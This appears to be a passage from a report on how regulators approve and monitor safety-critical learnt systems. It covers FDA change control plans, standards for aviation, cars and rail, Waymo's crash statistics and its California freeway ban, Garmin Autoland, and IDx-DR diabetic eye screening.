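Any approval based on testing has a problem when the model changes. US medical regulation has a route for this. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new application. The FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI, from December 2024, describes three parts:

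- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol for making them, including the data, the retraining, the tests with their acceptance criteria, and the release of the update;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, including how several changes might interact.

Suppose a company sells software that detects diabetic eye disease and wants to support a new retinal camera. Its plan might require 95% confidence that the retrained model's sensitivity is above 85% on images from that camera. If the model found the disease in 880 of 1,000 affected patients, the lower confidence limit would be about 86%, and the company could release the update. It could not use the plan to add detection of a different disease, because that would change the device's intended use.

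A plan needs protection against lucky results. If a company tried 20 versions whose true sensitivity was exactly 85%, and tested each on new patients, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. Small losses can also add up. If each update may be one percentage point worse than the last, the fifth could be five points worse than the original. Comparing every version with the one the FDA originally authorised would prevent this.

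The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn. A change does not require a new assessment if the developer specified it in advance and the original assessment covered it. Both routes let the regulator agree on the test before the new model exists, but the developer still needs evidence about that model. This suits companies that retrain often and can measure performance quickly. It would be much less useful for a function whose target takes millions of hours to verify.

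### The routes compared

The table shows each route as it stood in early December 2026.

| Route | Evidence required | Is a number required? | What it excludes | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, third edition, with TS 22440 (both unpublished) | Existing methods for class I, additional methods for class II | Yes, a SIL target for the safety function | Class III, in the draft of Part 1 | No, unless a law, regulator or contract requires it |
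| EASA's learning assurance | Domain, data, training, verification, implementation and monitoring | Performance measures linked to the aircraft's safety assessment | Level 3 and reinforcement learning, until the third issue is final | Not in general, but a special condition can bind one project |
| FAA roadmap | No specific set yet | No | Treats continued learning separately | No |
| ED-324/ARP6983 (draft) | A development process for trained components | Through the aircraft's safety assessment | Learning in service | Only if a regulator recognises it |
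| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Analysis of situations, data and errors, with a safety argument | Criteria chosen by the developer | ISO 21448 leaves component faults to ISO 26262 | No |
| UL 4600 | Independently assessed safety case | Criteria chosen by the developer | Vehicles that rely on a supervising driver | No |
| EN 50716 (AI amendment in draft) | Software development graded by SIL | No failure rate for software | No adopted method for trained models | No, but railway approvals commonly rely on it |
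| EU Machinery Regulation | Independent assessment of self-evolving safety components | No | This duty does not cover learning without a safety function | From 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Risk management, data, documentation, oversight and testing | Thresholds chosen by the developer | Most direct duties for aircraft, cars and trains | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
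| FDA change plan | Planned changes, test protocol and impact assessment | Acceptance criteria in the plan | Changes to the intended use | Optional, but binding once authorised |

### Does a careful process establish a failure rate?

Critics of these routes object that evidence about a process does not establish a failure rate. Two companies could follow the same process equally well and have similar records of data collection, reviews and training, yet one company's detector could miss one person in 1,000 and the other's one in 50. Only the first detector could meet a SIL 2 target, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 demands.

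Standard-setters have a reply that predates AI. The introduction to the draft of IEC 61508 concedes that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". Developers may still consider a safety function's target achieved if they have met all the standard's requirements, which the IEC bases on industry experience and judgement. Their argument is that engineers have used these methods for decades and the resulting systems have been safe enough.

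This is a reasonable answer for the light curtain's logic, whose developers correct every error they find. It does not work for a detector that misses people in its acceptance test. If the test shows that the detector misses one person in 50, documentation cannot justify a claim that it misses only one in 1,000. The evidence has to include the measured miss rate, as it does in EASA's framework.

The objection can also go too far, because a measured rate is reliable only if the process that produced it was sound. Suppose a detector misses 5% of people in new images but none in the images it has memorised. If half the test images had accidentally come from its training set, the measured miss rate would be 2.5%. An assessor could discover this from the records of how the developers divided their data, but not from the test score.

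For lenient targets, good records and a large enough test can support each other. For the strictest targets, the test would take too long, so developers would have to rely on the argument from experience. Standards bodies could improve the statistical methods. ISO/IEC's *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Reliability assessment of AI systems*, a proposed technical specification that went to a ballot in November 2024, would provide methods for measuring the reliability of AI. But better methods would not make up for the missing hours of operation, and learning assurance does not yet have a service record like that of conventional aviation software.

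## What has the record of approved systems shown?

Some learnt systems are already in service. Waymo's robotaxis have the largest record, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. But "approved" can mean several things. Permission to operate lets a company run a system in stated places and conditions until the authority restricts or withdraws it. Approval as a product lets a manufacturer sell a system for a stated use. Certification to an integrity level is an assessor's finding that a component meets a standard's requirements for that level.

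### Permission to drive in California

Waymo has permission to operate. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles to federal safety standards, which do not measure how well an automated system drives. California therefore issues its own permits. A manufacturer must test its vehicles with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy them (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Rules from April 2026 require 50,000 test miles in each phase for light vehicles.

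Driving 50,000 miles can expose a very bad system, but that distance is too short to show that a system is as safe as a human driver. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have about one injury crash per 265,000 miles. A car that crashed ten times as often would have a 15% chance of driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can also withdraw a permit after issuing it. A California State Assembly paper describes Waymo as the only company with a deployment permit and notes that Cruise, whose car dragged a pedestrian in 2023, lost its permit.

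### 82% fewer injury crashes than whom?

The table shows how many crashes Waymo's cars had and how many human drivers would have had over the same distance, according to a comparison that Waymo publishes. The figures in the first three rows are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo reports.

| Kind of crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
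| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Injury, between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |

The human figures come from police reports and traffic counts for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo makes two main adjustments. It raises the human injury rate because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, and it gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Without the first adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The comparison includes all crashes, regardless of fault.

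Random variation has little effect on the main result. If crashes follow a Poisson distribution, as Waymo assumes, 183 crashes give a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 85% for the reduction. The interval for the most severe category is wider, about 85% to 99%, because it includes only three crashes. These intervals do not account for errors in the human baseline, which are harder to estimate.

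Robotaxis drive at different times of day from other cars, which could bias comparisons of their crash rates. Waymo's researchers examined this in an earlier analysis of 127 million miles (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, *Do time of day and day of week matter*). Waymo's cars drove proportionately more late at night and in dense areas, when and where human drivers crash more often. Compared with human drivers at the same times and places, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes (95% confidence interval 77% to 88%).

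In an independent study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also reports a reduction, with 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police.

Results for single cities are less consistent. In Waymo's analysis, San Francisco shows the largest reduction, with 90% fewer injury crashes. In the IIHS study, reportable crashes there fell by only 35%, about half the reduction in Phoenix or Los Angeles. The two studies cover different years and kinds of crash, so both figures could be right, but a regulator deciding about one city would want to know why they differ so much.

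The baseline is also the average driver, not the competent driver described in the new United Nations rules. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for alert, sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. To match Waymo's cars, such drivers would need an injury crash rate per mile less than a fifth of the average driver's. That seems unlikely, though the data cannot rule it out.

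### What can 271 million miles show about deaths?

At an average of 20 miles per hour, Waymo's distance amounts to 13.6 million hours. If nobody had died in a crash involving one of its cars, the 3/*n* rule would give a 95% upper limit of

$$\frac{3}{13.6\text{ million hours}}\approx 2.2\times10^{-7}\ \text{fatal crashes per hour.}$$

Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries, so its table does not show how many of the three severe crashes were fatal. If all three were fatal, the limit would rise to 5.7 × 10<sup>-7</sup>.

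| Rate | Per hour at 20 mph | Miles per event |
|---|---:|---:|
| Upper limit for Waymo with three fatal crashes | 5.7 × 10<sup>-7</sup> | 35 million |
| US average for road deaths, 2023 | 2.5 × 10<sup>-7</sup> | 80 million |
| Upper limit for Waymo with no fatal crashes | 2.2 × 10<sup>-7</sup> | 90 million |
| EU's indicative criterion for deaths | 1.0 × 10<sup>-7</sup> | 200 million |

Even without a death, Waymo's record would only just support a claim that its cars are safer than the US average. It would not be enough to show that they meet the EU criterion, which would take 600 million miles without a death. Aviation's limit of 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour would take 60 billion miles, about 220 times as far as Waymo's cars have driven.

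The US average is also an imperfect comparison. It includes freeways and rural roads, where people drive faster, and it counts each death once, whereas a tally like Waymo's would count a fatal crash between two cars against both. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. The large reduction in serious injuries makes a high death rate unlikely, but that is an inference from other crashes.

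The record also combines many versions of the software. Waymo explains that splitting the miles by version would leave too little data for each. The record therefore describes how the service has performed so far, and Waymo has to show by other means that its next update is safe. It says it tests each release against acceptance criteria and sets out its argument that the release is safe in a safety case.

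### Three cars in one construction zone

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November, the state's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways.

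KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* quotes the DMV's reason for the November order, an "imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo vehicles had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Restrictions and corrections after similar incidents in May had not solved the problem. According to Potter, Waymo had paused freeway trips that month, filed a recall in June describing more than a dozen incursions, and resumed service later in the year. After the November order, it paused driverless freeway trips in all five areas where it had offered them, including those outside California.

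Two more recalls followed on 20 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. According to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), the recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, and one still had no fix at the end of the month.

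The ban is consistent with the crash statistics, because Waymo's comparison excludes freeways and counts an incursion only if it ends in a crash. Waymo said that no collision or injury occurred on Route 101. But even if one incursion in 50 injured a worker, there would be a 74% chance that 15 incursions would injure nobody. The DMV had good reason to act before the crash statistics showed a problem.

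The incident also shows how systematic failures affect a fleet. When a distracted person drives into a construction zone, the drivers behind may still notice the barriers. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake under the same conditions, so several can fail at once in a rare situation. One successful correction can also improve every car. Potter reports that before the cars return to freeways, the DMV wants proof that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has not said how many tests that would take.

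### An aircraft that lands itself by rules

Garmin's Autoland, by contrast, makes its decisions using conventional rules. It lands a small aircraft in an emergency when the pilot can no longer fly. A passenger presses a button, or the system activates itself. It chooses an airport by criteria such as distance, fuel, weather and runway length, announces the emergency by radio, follows a satellite-guided path to the runway, lands and stops the engine. The FAA first certified it in May 2020 on the Piper M600, a single-engine turboprop. That certification approved Autoland as a product, as part of that type of aircraft.

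Autoland's first complete use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots on board lost cabin pressure over Colorado, and the system activated automatically. According to the operator, the pilots put on oxygen masks and stayed conscious, but chose to leave the system in control. It landed the aircraft safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

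One success is weak statistical evidence. By the formula for failure-free tests, it supports, at 95% confidence, only the claim that the system fails in less than 95% of emergencies. The case for Autoland therefore rests mainly on what its developers showed before certification. They could write down what the system should do because it works with measured quantities such as position, altitude and fuel. It does not have to recognise a runway in an image. Nor does it have to detect other aircraft visually, since air traffic controllers can clear the area after its radio call.

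Some Autoland failures are also easier to accept because a plane whose only pilot is unconscious will almost certainly crash without it, so even a system that sometimes failed would save lives. Taking control from a healthy pilot is a more worrying error, but that pilot can switch Autoland off.

Learnt vision systems for aircraft are designed to do what Autoland avoids. Daedalean's traffic detector, which Cima and colleagues use as their main example, uses a neural network to detect other aircraft in camera images, then conventional filtering and tracking to follow them from frame to frame. Daedalean worked with the avionics manufacturers Honeywell and Avidyne to bring such products to market. In January 2024, it described its visual awareness system as still "on a path to certification".

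Cima and colleagues' joint work with EASA was not an approval of the product, and their report includes a disclaimer that it creates no expectation of future certification. Autoland's manufacturer could rely on established rules for conventional software, but the corresponding rules for learnt components are still in draft.

### A certificate for the train's brakes

Railways have run driverless trains for decades, mostly on closed metro lines. In *Certifying AI in Safety-Critical Systems*, Lauthier (2026) says main-line railways are harder to automate because the public can reach the track and roads cross it. Trains there need to detect obstacles, and developers increasingly use trained models to do this. Lauthier calls AI "exceptionally difficult to certify" at SIL 3 and 4 without extensive extra controls, and names no learnt component that has reached either level.

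One of Lauthier's strategies is to keep the AI out of the vital safety function. For example, a model might advise the driver when to accelerate and brake to stay on schedule, while a conventional train protection system at SIL 4 enforces the speed limit and the point where the train must stop. The safety certificate covers the protection system, and the model can be wrong without causing a collision with another train.

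This works less well for obstacle detection. A conventional protection system uses information about signals, track and speed. It usually cannot detect a car stuck on a level crossing, so it usually won't brake if the model misses the car. The model may still help a human driver who is also watching the track, but a driverless train would need another way to detect obstacles.

Lauthier's other strategies include using two channels with different hardware, models and training data. The logic that chooses between the channels then becomes safety-critical itself, and it can prevent the system from using the better model's answer. Another strategy is to freeze the model after approval. The railway would monitor the model's performance and set thresholds in advance for when it needs certifying again.

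### What SIL 1 means for a camera

In industry, a camera sensor from Invanta that uses learnt perception has reached SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level. Even SIL 1 can be hard to meet, because a function that acts often must have fewer than 10<sup>-5</sup> dangerous failures per hour. If people walked into a robot cell ten times an hour and every missed person counted as a dangerous failure, the sensor would have to miss fewer than one entry in a million. Developers would need three million entries without a miss to support this at 95% confidence.

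Assessors can instead apply the hourly limit to random hardware failures and treat recognition errors as systematic failures, which the development process has to control. In that case, a factory cannot tell from the SIL 1 label alone how many people the sensor will miss. It also needs the manufacturer's measured miss rate and the test conditions, including distance, lighting, clothing and posture. The Munich team's hard cases, such as crouching workers and protective suits, would be good conditions to check first.

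### Software that makes a diagnosis

IDx-DR, the software for diabetic eye disease, is approved as a product and now sold as LumineticsCore. It decides, without a doctor interpreting the photographs, whether a patient should see an eye specialist. For the trial behind its authorisation, researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. They compared the software's results with those of expert graders, who had more detailed images. They had all the data needed to compare results for 819 participants.

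The software exceeded both thresholds, but only 198 of the 819 participants had the disease at the level the software is meant to detect. The 95% confidence interval for its measured sensitivity of 87.2% therefore ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could have been below the 85% threshold. A trial with the same observed result would have needed about 620 patients with the disease to show with 95% confidence that sensitivity exceeded the threshold.

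The authorisation covered only adults aged 22 or older who had diabetes but no previous diagnosis of diabetic eye disease, and it specified one model of camera. The software checks only for diabetic eye disease that is more than mild, so a negative result does not rule out mild disease or other eye conditions. It gives no result if the photographs are too poor. In the trial, it gave a result for 96% of the patients whose images the experts could grade.

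### How would anyone notice a mistake?

Each approval covers a limited use, and most of these systems have some protection that does not depend on the model being right. The systems differ more in how easily people can discover errors after approval.

| System | Kind of approval | What can limit the harm from an error | How people might discover the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's cars | Permission to operate | Remote staff can advise a car that asks for help | Crash reports, police reports, videos by other road users |
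| Garmin Autoland (no learnt perception) | Product | A conscious pilot can take over | Every activation attracts attention |
| AI advice to a train driver | SIL 4 for the train protection system only | Train protection applies the brakes | Records of each intervention |
| Factory camera | SIL 1 | Conventional scanner close to the machine, if fitted | Comparison with the scanner, or an injury |
| IDx-DR | Product | Repeat examination, usually after a year | A later diagnosis |

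Waymo's remote staff offer the weakest protection in the table against silent errors, because a car that has failed to detect a construction zone may not send them a request for help. A conventional scanner can stop a robot arm whenever anything comes close, but a car in traffic must constantly pass close to other vehicles. The car therefore depends more than a robot arm does on perception, and on people outside the company noticing when perception fails.

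Medical errors can stay hidden for longer. If IDx-DR misses the disease, the patient goes home with a negative result. A doctor who finds the disease a year later may not know whether it was visible in the original photographs. Manufacturers have to report serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, but they can report only those they learn about. Specialists could estimate the miss rate directly by re-examining a random sample of negative results.

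For cars, federal rules require companies to report crashes but not how many miles their vehicles drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but IIHS found that Waymo's competitors do not, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. A regulator that relies on service experience to confirm its approvals could make mileage reports a condition of the permit.
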